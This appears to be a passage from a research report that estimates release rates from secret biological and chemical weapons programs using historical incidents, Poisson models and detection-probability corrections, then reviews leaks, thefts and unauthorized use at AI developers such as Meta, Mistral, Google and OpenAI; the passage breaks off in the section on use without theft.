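In *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?*, Carl Shulman (2020) applied the NIAID rate of one infection per 100 person-years to the Soviet biological weapons program. Shulman used a total staff of 50,000 at Biopreparat and the military laboratories over 20 years, or 1,000,000 person-years, which gives 10,000 infections. If only the scientists, about 10,000 of them, ran risks comparable to those at NIAID, the total would be 200,000 person-years and 2,000 infections.

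Shulman found the accidents in Alibek's memoir consistent with such rates. Besides the releases at Sverdlovsk and Aralsk, Alibek mentions 20 scientists infected with glanders (a bacterial disease of horses), three accidents with plague, two with syringes, and his own tularemia infection. He describes a stressful period with one or two accidents a week, though it is unclear what he counted as an accident. He also thought dozens of staff had died, perhaps more than 100.

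The deaths allow a rough check. A 1976 survey of 3,921 laboratory infections, which Shulman cites, found that 4.2 percent were fatal. At that rate, 2,000 to 10,000 infections would have killed 84 to 420 people. The American weapons program lost three workers out of more than 400 infected, or about 0.7 percent, which implies 14 to 71 Soviet deaths. Alibek's estimate falls within these ranges, but they are so wide that almost any plausible number would.

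Fort Detrick (formerly Camp Detrick) offers a better check because its figures do not depend on Alibek. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis 2022) cites a review of medical records that found more than 400 infections there between 1943 and 1969. If the staff had stayed at its wartime level of about 3,900, the total would be roughly 100,000 person-years and the rate 0.4 infections per 100 person-years. Applying that rate to Shulman's million person-years, which also count all staff, gives about 4,000 infections.

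At the CDC's rate, the whole Soviet program would have had only 32 to 160 infections, which is hard to believe because the much smaller American program had more than 400. The most plausible estimate is a total in the low thousands, although the two programs differed in ways that affect the comparison. Soviet workers had some vaccines and antibiotics that the Americans of the 1940s lacked, but Soviet industrial safety was generally worse.

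### Why there was no pandemic

Thousands of Soviet workers could have caught dangerous diseases without starting a pandemic, Shulman argues, because nearly all the agents spread poorly between people. He lists 33 that the Soviet program reportedly studied, including several crop and livestock diseases. Of these, only smallpox and influenza could have kept spreading from person to person in the Soviet Union of the 1980s, with each patient infecting more than one other on average. Soviet researchers had failed to defeat the smallpox vaccine, and influenza killed a far smaller share of its victims.

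The known releases fit this explanation, since the anthrax at Sverdlovsk did not pass between people, and vaccination and quarantine stopped the smallpox at Aralsk.

Civilian laboratories that handled more contagious viruses did cause outbreaks. Shulman quotes a review of British smallpox cases between 1963 and 1978, in which travelers brought in only four cases while three escapes from two accredited laboratories caused at least 80, three of them fatal. The SARS virus escaped six times from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Only the Beijing infections spread to other people, and the authorities contained that outbreak. It is therefore unlikely that good containment alone prevented a Soviet pandemic.

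Shulman adds that natural diseases that are both very deadly and very contagious must be rare, because humanity could not have survived many of them. The Soviet program still put a large part of its effort into smallpox and looked for ways around the vaccine. He concludes that 1980s biotechnology limited the program, and that a future one with the same aims and better tools might succeed.

Such a program might need only a few infections to start a pandemic. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) simulates the accidental infection of a laboratory worker, and Lipsitch and Inglesby summarize the risk of wide spread as 10 to 20 percent. Simpler models give 5 to 60 percent. If each infection had a 10 to 20 percent chance of spreading widely, ten infections would give a 65 to 89 percent chance that at least one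 did.

Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a virus like the original COVID-19 strain in a community of 1,000 people. Without routine testing of laboratory staff, a single infection led to 50 or more cases 42 percent of the time. An outbreak of 50 cases is much smaller than a pandemic, so the two results do not conflict.

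All of these simulations assume that the worker can infect others. A program that vaccinated its staff, as the Soviet one did against smallpox, would face a lower risk. Shulman's argument does not establish how likely a state is to build such a pathogen, but he regards the absence of any visible release of an engineered pandemic as some evidence that no large program has secretly produced such weapons in recent decades.

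### Accidental release and deliberate use

Shulman also compares accidental release with deliberate use. A pathogen that spreads worldwide would kill the attacker's own population, so using it deliberately would be close to national suicide. He treats the rate of nuclear weapons use, which he puts at less than once in several centuries for each nuclear power, as an upper limit on the rate of deliberate use. He estimates that accidental releases from the Soviet program were at least ten times as frequent.

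The figures roughly support him. Nuclear-armed states have together held their weapons for about 500 country-years and used them in one war. The Soviet biological program lasted 64 years and had at least two releases that reached the public, counting the probable weapons test behind the Aralsk outbreak. That is one every 32 years, about sixteen times the rate of nuclear use.

The comparison only works for weapons that would also harm the user. Japan used cholera and plague against China because it expected the effects to stay there. A government that had secretly vaccinated its own people might also consider a pandemic weapon usable, though it could hardly protect its allies and trading partners.

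Shulman also leaves out misuse by individuals. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a report on American research with potential pandemic pathogens, in which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent and judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk. This means that accidents are not the only serious danger from such a program. It does not contradict Shulman, since theft by an insider is different from a state's decision to attack.

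### American incident reports

Laws passed after the 2001 anthrax letters require registered organizations to report any possible theft, loss or release of a select agent (HHS OIG, *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release*, 2018). These reports form the largest record available, though most of the incidents caused no harm. From 2004 to 2010, the record contains 639 release reports and the 11 infections, none of which was fatal or spread further. It contains no thefts and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments.

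Scientific American's *Nearly 400 Accidents with Dangerous Pathogens and Biotoxins Reported in U.S. Labs* describes an earlier CDC count of 395 possible releases between 2003 and 2009. Of these, 196 were an unspecified "loss of containment", 77 were spills, and 46 were injuries from needles or other sharp objects. Seven people caught an infection.

These numbers depend heavily on what laboratories are told to report. The US Army's institute for infectious diseases recorded 6 incidents in 11,011 entries to its BSL-4 laboratories in 2010, a rate of 0.054 percent. The next year the rate was nearly five times higher, at 0.261 percent, because the institute had begun to record tiny holes in the outer layer of gloves.

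Some organizations did not report incidents as required. Texas A&M University did not report a researcher's brucellosis infection in 2006, or three workers' exposures to Q fever, and the CDC later ordered it to stop work with select agents. The CDC worried that organizations that reported nothing for years might be more dangerous than those that reported regularly. Reports can also miss infections without symptoms, because high-containment laboratories do not routinely test staff who feel well.

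Newer figures show a similar pattern of causes. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) cites a study of 309 incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal, and attributes 69.3 percent to mistakes in procedure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) covers 128 incidents in reports to the US National Institutes of Health and attributes 67.2 percent to human error. These percentages suggest that equipment alone would not prevent most accidents, but they don't measure how often accidents happen.

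### Two collections of incidents

Manheim and Lewis collected 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016, both accidents and deliberate attacks. They included only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and left out infections caught while treating patients. They searched unsystematically, starting from existing reviews, press reports and government documents and following the references in each. Many cases came from the Sunshine Project, a defunct group that had requested safety records from American universities.

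The list shows what kinds of accident happen, but a rate calculated from it would be badly misleading. Most of the incidents are American, largely because researchers and journalists can demand records in the United States. Few date from before 2003, which the paper attributes more to missing records than to better safety. Two entries, both for foot-and-mouth disease in 1978 at Plum Island, a US government laboratory, may describe the same outbreak.

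For secret programs, the list adds one allegation to the cases already described. In 1999 an outbreak in Oblivskaya, in southern Russia, hospitalized 69 people and killed six. The writer Alexander Kouzminov attributed it to an accidental release of a laboratory-made virus and inferred a cover-up. Only he claims that a weapons program was responsible, so the claim is graded as alleged.

A survey in Belgium shows how much such collections can miss. Public sources listed three laboratory-acquired infections there, but laboratory staff anonymously reported 74 to 95 more for the years 2007 to 2012. Of these, 19 to 26 involved dangerous pathogens, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. If the figures are comparable, about 3 or 4 percent of the infections had become public. The survey included hospital and diagnostic laboratories, so the percentage might be different for research laboratories.

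In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) list 70 laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. They studied seven in detail, using four literature databases, news articles and government reports, to find features that distinguish such outbreaks from natural ones. They chose these seven because enough information existed, so the sample favors large or controversial outbreaks. One was the 2019 leak of *Brucella* bacteria from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, which infected more than 10,000 people.

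In this list, 56 of the 70 leaks, or 80 percent, caused cases in the community, and 29 caused deaths. Accidents that infect nobody outside the laboratory rarely get into such a list, so the 80 percent figure overstates the share of all laboratory accidents that spread to the public. None of the 11 infections in the CDC's record spread to anyone else.

Neither collection gives an accident rate per worker or per laboratory. Seventy leaks in 124 years is a little more than one every two years, but nobody knows how many laboratories were operating in that time or how many people worked in them. A rise in recorded leaks could mean that laboratories became less safe, that there were more of them, or that more people were looking for leaks.

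### Open laboratories as a guide to secret ones

Even for open laboratories, scientists disagree about whether an average accident rate applies to each one. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose influenza experiments helped start the dispute over such research, objected to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates. His laboratory had extra physical barriers, vaccinated its staff and kept antiviral drugs at hand. According to *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015), Fouchier put the risk of infection below one in ten million per person-year and calculated that his kind of work would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

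That figure is far too low to believe. Fouchier relied partly on there having been no confirmed influenza infection in such laboratories for decades, but it would take about 30 million person-years without an infection to establish a rate that low from experience alone. He also assumed that the barriers work as designed, but most recorded incidents involve somebody not following a procedure. He was right, though, that precautions differ between laboratories and that an average can overstate the risk at a careful one.

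Weapons programs were probably more dangerous than open laboratories because they grew pathogens in bulk and turned them into sprays. *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents in unvaccinated laboratory workers* (Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues, 2004) describes the old American program as a high-risk setting and predicts that infections will be infrequent in today's biodefense research. Secrecy also makes it easier to leave accidents unreported, which prevents other laboratories from learning from them.

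But laboratories have become safer since the time of the best-documented weapons programs. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) reports that infections at the army's institute fell significantly as equipment and practices improved. Manheim and Lewis think accidents are almost certainly less likely in any weapons program operating now than in past ones, but say that nobody knows how such a program would compare with other laboratories.

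The Fort Detrick record is a better guide to the Soviet program than any modern laboratory's, because the work was similar and investigators could check the medical files. A modern secret program would probably have fewer infections than Fort Detrick's 0.4 per 100 person-years but more than the 0.016 in the CDC's reports, since those reports come from open laboratories and miss some infections even there.

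## The yearly chance of a release, allowing for concealment

Most infected workers never pass their disease on, so we estimate the yearly chance that a program lets a pathogen out by counting releases rather than infections and dividing by program-years. The Soviet biological program is the natural place to start. Its two best-documented releases, at Aralsk in 1971 and Sverdlovsk in 1979, both happened after the Second World War, when records are better.

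### Two releases in 46 years

Two releases in the 46 years from 1946 to 1992 give a rate of 4.3 percent a year, or one release every 23 years on average. Shulman started from laboratory infection rates instead, and also expected a large illegal program to have a release within a few decades.

Turning a yearly rate into a chance over a decade requires an assumption about how accidents fall in time. The usual one is that they follow a Poisson process. In plain words, an accident is equally likely at any moment, and having one makes the next neither more nor less likely, as with repeated throws of a die. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) describes a version of this as the prevalent model of accidents today, one that treats how often accidents happen separately from how much damage each does. If λ is the yearly rate, the chance of exactly *k* accidents in *t* years is

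P(*k*) = e^(−λ*t*) (λ*t*)ᵏ / *k*!

At the Soviet rate, λ*t* over ten years is 0.435. The formula gives a 65 percent chance of no release, 28 percent of exactly one and 7 percent of two or more, so the chance of at least one is 35 percent.

Real programs do not fit the assumption exactly. After Abram Berlin carried plague to Moscow in the 1930s, the authorities moved his institute to an island, which should have made a repeat less likely. The Soviet program expanded greatly in the 1970s, so its rate of releases probably rose. The two postwar releases came eight years apart, but two releases scattered at random over 46 years would fall that close together about a third of the time, so the dates are no reason to abandon the model.

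The small number of events matters much more. A 95 percent interval runs from the rate at which two or more releases would happen only 2.5 percent of the time to the rate at which two or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. For two events in 46 years, that is about 0.5 to 16 percent a year, a thirtyfold range. Over ten years, the chance of at least one release is between 5 and 79 percent.

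### Other choices of cases and years

The Aralsk outbreak is only slightly more likely than not to have come from a weapons test. Counting Sverdlovsk alone lowers the ten-year chance of a release to 20 percent. Counting Sverdlovsk, Aralsk and the alleged anthrax leak at Kirov in 1953 raises it to 48 percent.

A doubtful case can also count as a fraction of a release. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an outbreak counted as 0.3 of an event if a panel of experts thought there was a 30 percent chance that it had come from a laboratory. With Aralsk at 0.6, for example, the Soviet total is 1.6 releases and the ten-year chance is 29 percent.

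The American biological program had no confirmed release in its 26 years. Together, the American and Soviet programs had two releases in 72 program-years, or 2.8 percent a year, which implies a chance of about 24 percent over ten years. The American record does not establish that the American program was safer, because a program with the Soviet rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of going 26 years without a release.

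A wider reference class lowers the figure further. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* lists the dates of known offensive programs, and eight states had one after 1945: Canada, France, Iraq, Poland, South Africa, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Their programs total about 176 program-years, although Poland's end date is uncertain. Britain's exposure of the trawler *Carella* to plague in 1952 brings the number of releases to three, which gives a 1.7 percent chance of a release per year and a 16 percent chance over ten years.

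The chemical programs give similar results. From 1946 until the United States began destroying its stockpile in 1990, its only confirmed release was the nerve agent that killed the Utah sheep in 1968. One release in 44 years is 2.3 percent a year, or 20 percent in ten years. The 95 percent interval, 0.06 to 13 percent a year, is even wider than the Soviet biological one. Extending the period to 2023, when destruction ended, adds the sarin release from the Tooele smokestack in 2000 and raises the ten-year figure to 23 percent. The Okinawa accident does not count because it was a worker exposure.

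Adding 46 Soviet years with no known chemical release gives a combined rate half the American one, but the missing Soviet records make this the least reliable estimate in the table.

| Releases counted | Program-years | Releases per 100 program-years | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk only | 46, Soviet | 2.2 | 20% |
| Aralsk and Sverdlovsk | 46, Soviet | 4.3 | 35% |
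| The same, plus Kirov | 46, Soviet | 6.5 | 48% |
| Berlin's plague, Aralsk and Sverdlovsk | 64, Soviet from 1928 | 4.7 | 37% |
| Aralsk and Sverdlovsk | 72, Soviet and American | 2.8 | 24% |
| *Carella*, Aralsk and Sverdlovsk | 176, eight states | 1.7 | 16% |
| Utah sheep | 44, American chemical | 2.3 | 20% |
| Utah sheep | 90, American and Soviet chemical | 1.1 | 11% |

The years when a program tests outdoors are probably its most dangerous. Dugway had one release in its 16 years of open-air spraying, from 1953 to 1969, which is 6 percent a year, almost three times the rate for the whole period. The Aralsk outbreak probably came from an outdoor test too.

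### Dividing by the detection probability

All of these figures assume that the public now knows about every release. To drop that assumption, divide the number of known releases by the detection probability. If half of all releases come to light, two known releases imply about four in total. The Soviet rate doubles to 8.7 percent a year, and the ten-year chance rises from 35 to 58 percent. With *n* known releases in *T* program-years and a detection probability *d*, the chance of at least one release in *t* years is

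1 − e^(−*nt*/(*dT*)).

The division works because, if every release has the same independent chance of becoming known, the known releases also follow a Poisson process, but with a lower rate. *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches* (2022) uses the same step for workplace safety, multiplying the rate at which people do tasks by the share of tasks that have a particular outcome. It also assumes that every injury and near miss is recorded, an assumption that doesn't hold for a secret program.

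Releases do not become public independently of one another, because one political event can change the detection probability for a whole program. Berlin's infection, the Kirov allegation, the Marburg death at Vector and the Aralsk outbreak all became public within about ten years of the Soviet collapse. If the Soviet Union had survived, the public might know only about Sverdlovsk.

The formula also fails when there are no known releases, because zero divided by *d* is still zero. For the American biological program, which had no known releases in 26 years, the correction has to be applied to the upper bound instead. The 95 percent upper bound is about 12 percent a year, and a detection probability of one half raises it to 23 percent.

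In some fields, researchers can measure how much goes unreported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports to do this for incidents that residents report to a public agency. The first report shows that an incident exists, and the number of later reports shows how readily people report it. If most known incidents have many reports, few others can have gone unreported. The method assumes that reports arrive at a steady rate, except for changes explained by the agency's response. It suits Soviet accidents poorly because the accounts came in a burst, several of them rely on the same witness, and there are only two releases to compare.

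The delays before each release became known are a rougher guide. Four biological releases now count as confirmed or probable: Sverdlovsk, Berlin's plague, the *Carella* and Aralsk. In 1990 the public had heard only of Sverdlovsk. So at most a quarter of the releases were publicly known then, and the share was smaller if today's list is also incomplete.

The share made public should have risen in the many years since then. Suppose that half of the releases still secret become public every 30 years, about the delay at Aralsk. Any release between 1946 and 1992 would now be 34 to 80 years old. If releases were spread evenly over that period, about 70 percent would be public by now. If half become public only every 60 years, about the longest delay on the list, the share is a little under 50 percent.

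Both figures are probably too high. The list of known delays leaves out releases that are still secret, whose delays will be longer or will never end. Witnesses die, and officials destroy files, as they did with most of the papers about the *Carella*. The Soviet defense ministry ran both Compound 19 and the test site near Aralsk, and three of its laboratories have never opened to foreign inspectors. For a secret biological program, a detection probability between one quarter and three quarters is reasonable, with one half as a working value.

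| Detection probability | Soviet program: releases per 100 program-years | Soviet program: chance in ten years | Eight states: chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 4.3 | 35% | 16% |
| 3/4 | 5.8 | 44% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 8.7 | 58% | 29% |
| 1/4 | 17.4 | 82% | 49% |

These corrections don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few cases. If each release had a 50 percent chance of being detected, the interval for the yearly chance of a Soviet release would run from 1 to 31 percent.

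### Large outbreaks are harder to hide

The correction for concealment should be larger for smaller releases. The Sverdlovsk release, which killed at least 66 people, reached the Western press within six months. The Aralsk outbreak, with ten cases, stayed secret for 30 years, and the *Carella* incident, with no cases, stayed secret for about 50.

Suppose that a release on the scale of Sverdlovsk has a 90 percent chance of becoming known, and a small one has a 25 percent chance. Sverdlovsk then represents 1.1 large releases, and Aralsk represents four small ones. The total rate rises to 11 percent a year, but almost all of the increase comes from small releases. The ten-year chance of another Sverdlovsk rises only from 20 to 21 percent. Concealment can therefore hide many minor releases without hiding many disasters, and the 58 percent figure is not the chance of a catastrophe.

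A contagious pathogen is also hard to hide for long, since it either dies out or causes more and more cases. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, quote a result from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which simulated an escape in a country like the Netherlands. The chance that nobody detected the escape was 5 to 15 percent, depending mainly on how easily the virus spread and how often it caused symptoms. This is close to a best case for detection, in which doctors are free to report what they see.

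Even when an outbreak is noticed, however, its source may not be found. Williams, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that accidents with few or no infections may go unnoticed, while major outbreaks are difficult to trace. False accusations are easy to make, and the people responsible have strong reasons to hide their part. The record therefore overrepresents accidents of middling severity. It also overrepresents accidents in more open countries and those involving pathogens that could not plausibly have come from nature. Smallpox in the Soviet Union in 1971 was suspicious whatever its source, whereas anthrax already occurred around Sverdlovsk, which helped the story about tainted meat last for thirteen years.

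An influenza virus would be even harder to trace. A weapons program could have started an epidemic that everyone recorded as natural, and dividing by a detection probability based on Sverdlovsk would not correct for that. The Soviet program worked mostly on agents that spread poorly between people, so this gap matters less for the Soviet estimate than for estimates about a future program with different agents.

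### How the estimate goes wrong

Choosing a program because it leaked inflates the rate. Suppose ten identical programs each run for 20 years, with a true rate of 2 percent a year. On average, about three will have at least one release. Someone who studied only those three would find about 1.2 releases per program, or 6 percent a year, which is three times the true rate. Using the Soviet program is defensible because its size would put it on any list, but its rate describes very large programs, not secret programs in general.

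The same bias affects the choice of years. Shulman refers to multiple releases from the Soviet program "in a decade or so", which is true of 1971 to 1979. But a rate based on those years alone would be about 20 percent a year, which implies an 86 percent chance of a release in any ten years. The calculation should also include the other 36 years, when nothing is known to have escaped.

Counting infections as releases has an even larger effect. Williams and colleagues cite a crude rate of 1.73 exposures a year, which is the 71 incidents in Manheim and Lewis's collection divided by the 41 years it covers. Most of those incidents reached nobody outside a laboratory. The Soviet program probably had thousands of infections but only two known releases, neither of which began with a worker falling ill.

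Detection probabilities for infections are just as misleading when applied to releases. A 2019 review of the medical literature had found three of the 71 incidents, or 4 percent, and the anonymous survey in Belgium suggested a similar share for infections there. Dividing the two Soviet releases by 0.04 would give 50, more than one a year. The Soviet Union could easily have hidden 50 infections, but hardly 50 releases that made people ill.

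Treating programs of different sizes alike also makes small programs look safer or more dangerous than they were. Shulman describes the Soviet program as more than ten times the size of the American one, which was itself far larger than the rest, so most of the 176 program-years come from small programs. He estimates that the last 20 years of the Soviet program, which include one known release, amounted to about a million person-years. If the risk grew in proportion to staff, a program of 5,000 people would have about a 5 percent chance of a release in ten years, compared with 35 percent if every program had the Soviet program's yearly risk regardless of size.

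The right figure for a small program probably lies between those two. The Sverdlovsk release required only one production building with a missing filter, and a program with a tenth of the staff might still have such a building. At the Soviet rate per worker, the expected number of releases over the American program's roughly 100,000 person-years is only 0.1, so its clean record is weak evidence about safety.

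### Comparison with published forecasts

Most forecasts concern open research on viruses that could cause a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester use Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year and assume that ten laboratories work on such viruses for ten years. The chance of at least one escape is then 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰, or 18 percent. They count any unnoticed or unreported infection as an escape once the worker goes home, so they include many events that would harm nobody else.

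Their worst case uses the US government's first risk assessment for a new animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of an escape at about 70 percent over 50 years, or 2.4 percent a year. At that rate, ten laboratories have a 91 percent chance of an escape in ten years. If an escape had a 30 percent chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic would be 27 percent. The Kansas figure is a poor basis for estimating the risk at other laboratories, because it covers only the escape of foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, from a single site.

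The government later cut its estimate for the Kansas laboratory from 70 percent to 0.11 percent. A National Research Council committee objected that the new figure relied on overly optimistic and unsupported rates of human error. For influenza, *Gain-of-Function Research* compares Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year with Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years. Calculations that multiply the reliability of each safeguard can produce almost any low number. The program-level record has gaps, but it includes failures that nobody had thought to model.

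Klotz later estimated a 15.8 percent chance of a release over five years from 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu, and about a 2.5 percent chance of a pandemic. Cohen and colleagues think the true risk is probably higher, because his estimate covers only one class of pathogen and the number of high-containment laboratories has grown. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes Gryphon Scientific's estimate for the United States, doubles it to include deliberate misuse, and multiplies by four to include research elsewhere. The result is 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year worldwide.

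In the tournament that Williams describes, 169 people made forecasts, only 14 of whom were experts in biological risk. The median expert in biological risk expected 0.5 laboratory escapes by 2050 that would each kill at least 1,000 people, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of prediction) expected 0.68. Either forecast works out to about 2 percent a year over 28 years. The participants disagreed about whether to count only confirmed escapes or also suspected ones and near misses. The same choice moves the Soviet figure from 20 to 48 percent.

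The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a later survey in which the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain capabilities. These estimates include deliberate epidemics, so they can't be used directly to check accident rates.

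The table converts the forecasts to ten years on the assumption that each yearly figure stays constant.

| Forecast | Event | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester | Escape from any of ten laboratories | 18%, worst case 91% |
| Klotz, as given by Cohen and colleagues | Release from any of 14 laboratories | 29% |
| Klotz, as given by Cohen and colleagues | Pandemic from any of 14 laboratories | 5% |
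| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Pandemic from research worldwide, including misuse | 0.2% to 8% |
| Williams | Laboratory escape that kills at least 1,000 people | 16% to 22% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic | 3%, or 14% with certain AI capabilities |

The pandemic forecasts are far below the Soviet release rate because most releases never spread widely. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate a 10 to 20 percent chance of wide spread from an infected influenza worker. If each release had that chance, a program with the Soviet release rate would have a 0.4 to 0.9 percent chance of causing a pandemic each year. Even before any correction for concealment, that puts a single program at the top of the range for all open research in the world. This estimate applies only to a program that works mainly on highly contagious viruses, which the Soviet program did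 not.

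## Leaks, thefts and escapes at AI developers

The record for AI developers covers only about four years, much less than for the weapons programs, but outsiders can see more of it. Several companies have published accounts of their own incidents, and journalists follow the industry closely. The longest known delay before an incident became public is about two years, compared with up to sixty for the Soviet plague case. Most of the incidents fall into the same five categories as those in the weapons programs. In a few, outsiders used a model or learned from its answers without having a copy.

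### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models meant for researchers. CyberScoop reported that Meta would give the weights to applicants it approved case by case. About a week after Meta began taking applications, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package, including models of up to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, copies kept spreading even though Meta asked for their removal. Someone also proposed adding the download link to Meta's own page for the LLaMA code.

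Nobody has publicly named the person who posted the link. The files probably came from someone Meta had approved, so the leak counts as a diversion. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, a 2023 statement from Hawley's office).

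The second leak came from a customer of Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 an unidentified model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan, and some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company often released models without warning. VentureBeat then reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer leaked it. The copy was quantized, meaning that someone had rounded the weights to shorter numbers so that the model would run on cheaper computers.

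The Decoder reported that early tests suggested Miqu was about as good as Mistral's strongest openly published model, or better, and that on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 beat it. But Mensch called it an old model, and Mistral had built it on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published. Mistral therefore lost less than the test results suggest.

In both leaks, the developer had chosen to send the weights to outsiders, and keeping them secret then depended on everyone who received them. As far as anyone knows, neither leak involved a break-in.

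A third case is harder to classify because its cause is only alleged. Shortly before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the model's files, totalling almost 820 gigabytes, appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* put "accidentally" in quotation marks when it described the leak. Meta published the weights for everyone on 23 July, so the leak gave downloaders only a short head start. However, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, the model ranked second of the 67 that Epoch, a research group, was tracking at the time. If a developer had meant to keep such a model private, a similar leak could not have been undone.

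No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a spy service would have no reason to post its copy online and the developer would still have the original. Klaus Fuchs went unidentified for four years, as long as the whole record of AI leaks and thefts. RAND wrote in 2024 that protecting weights well enough would require immediate investment.

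### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a cheaper version of their own model, but it becomes a security problem when a rival collects the answers under false pretenses.

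On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

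Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same thing earlier in the year, and in April a White House memo made a similar charge against foreign entities "principally based in China". PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the memo's charge "pure slander". The agencies and Anthropic may have relied on some of the same evidence, but Anthropic could observe the use of its own models directly. The extraction therefore counts as probable, and the Chinese government's knowledge of it as alleged.

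It is unclear how much the companies gained. According to Just Security, outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model, and the improvement probably depends on the capability the company is after and on its skill. A model's answers do not contain everything that its weights do. Distillation also happens through accounts that the developer provides, so it does not belong in a count of stolen weights.

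### Insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. He told investors he would build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

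Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, about 22 months after the first uploads. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, this was the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one machine for training and running models. They did not include model weights. They are closer to algorithmic insights than to weights, though they concern the computing systems more than the models, and a competitor with money and engineers could use them for years.

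Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government, or know that the theft will do so, but not that the government recruited the thief. According to evidence at trial, Ding meant to help two entities that the Chinese government controls, and had applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai. His is a confirmed diversion, but he is less like Fuchs, who was working for Soviet intelligence, than like Leonid Rink, the chemist who sold a nerve agent for his own profit.

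The second insider case has not come to trial. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco and concluded that it had been there for about two days. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 and was not authorized to use the room. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, other people's conversations.

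OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The criminal complaint did not explain why he might have wanted the recordings. Prosecutors later alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for his wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

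OpenAI found the recorder, so its existence is confirmed. The engineer's guilt and any foreign government's involvement are only alleged. If the charge is true, the recorder was meant to capture what the leading researchers and executives tell each other, which weight security does not protect.

### Use without theft

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies and about 40 other organizations so they could fix their own software before attackers had anything comparable. On the same day, a small group in a private online chat also began using the model.

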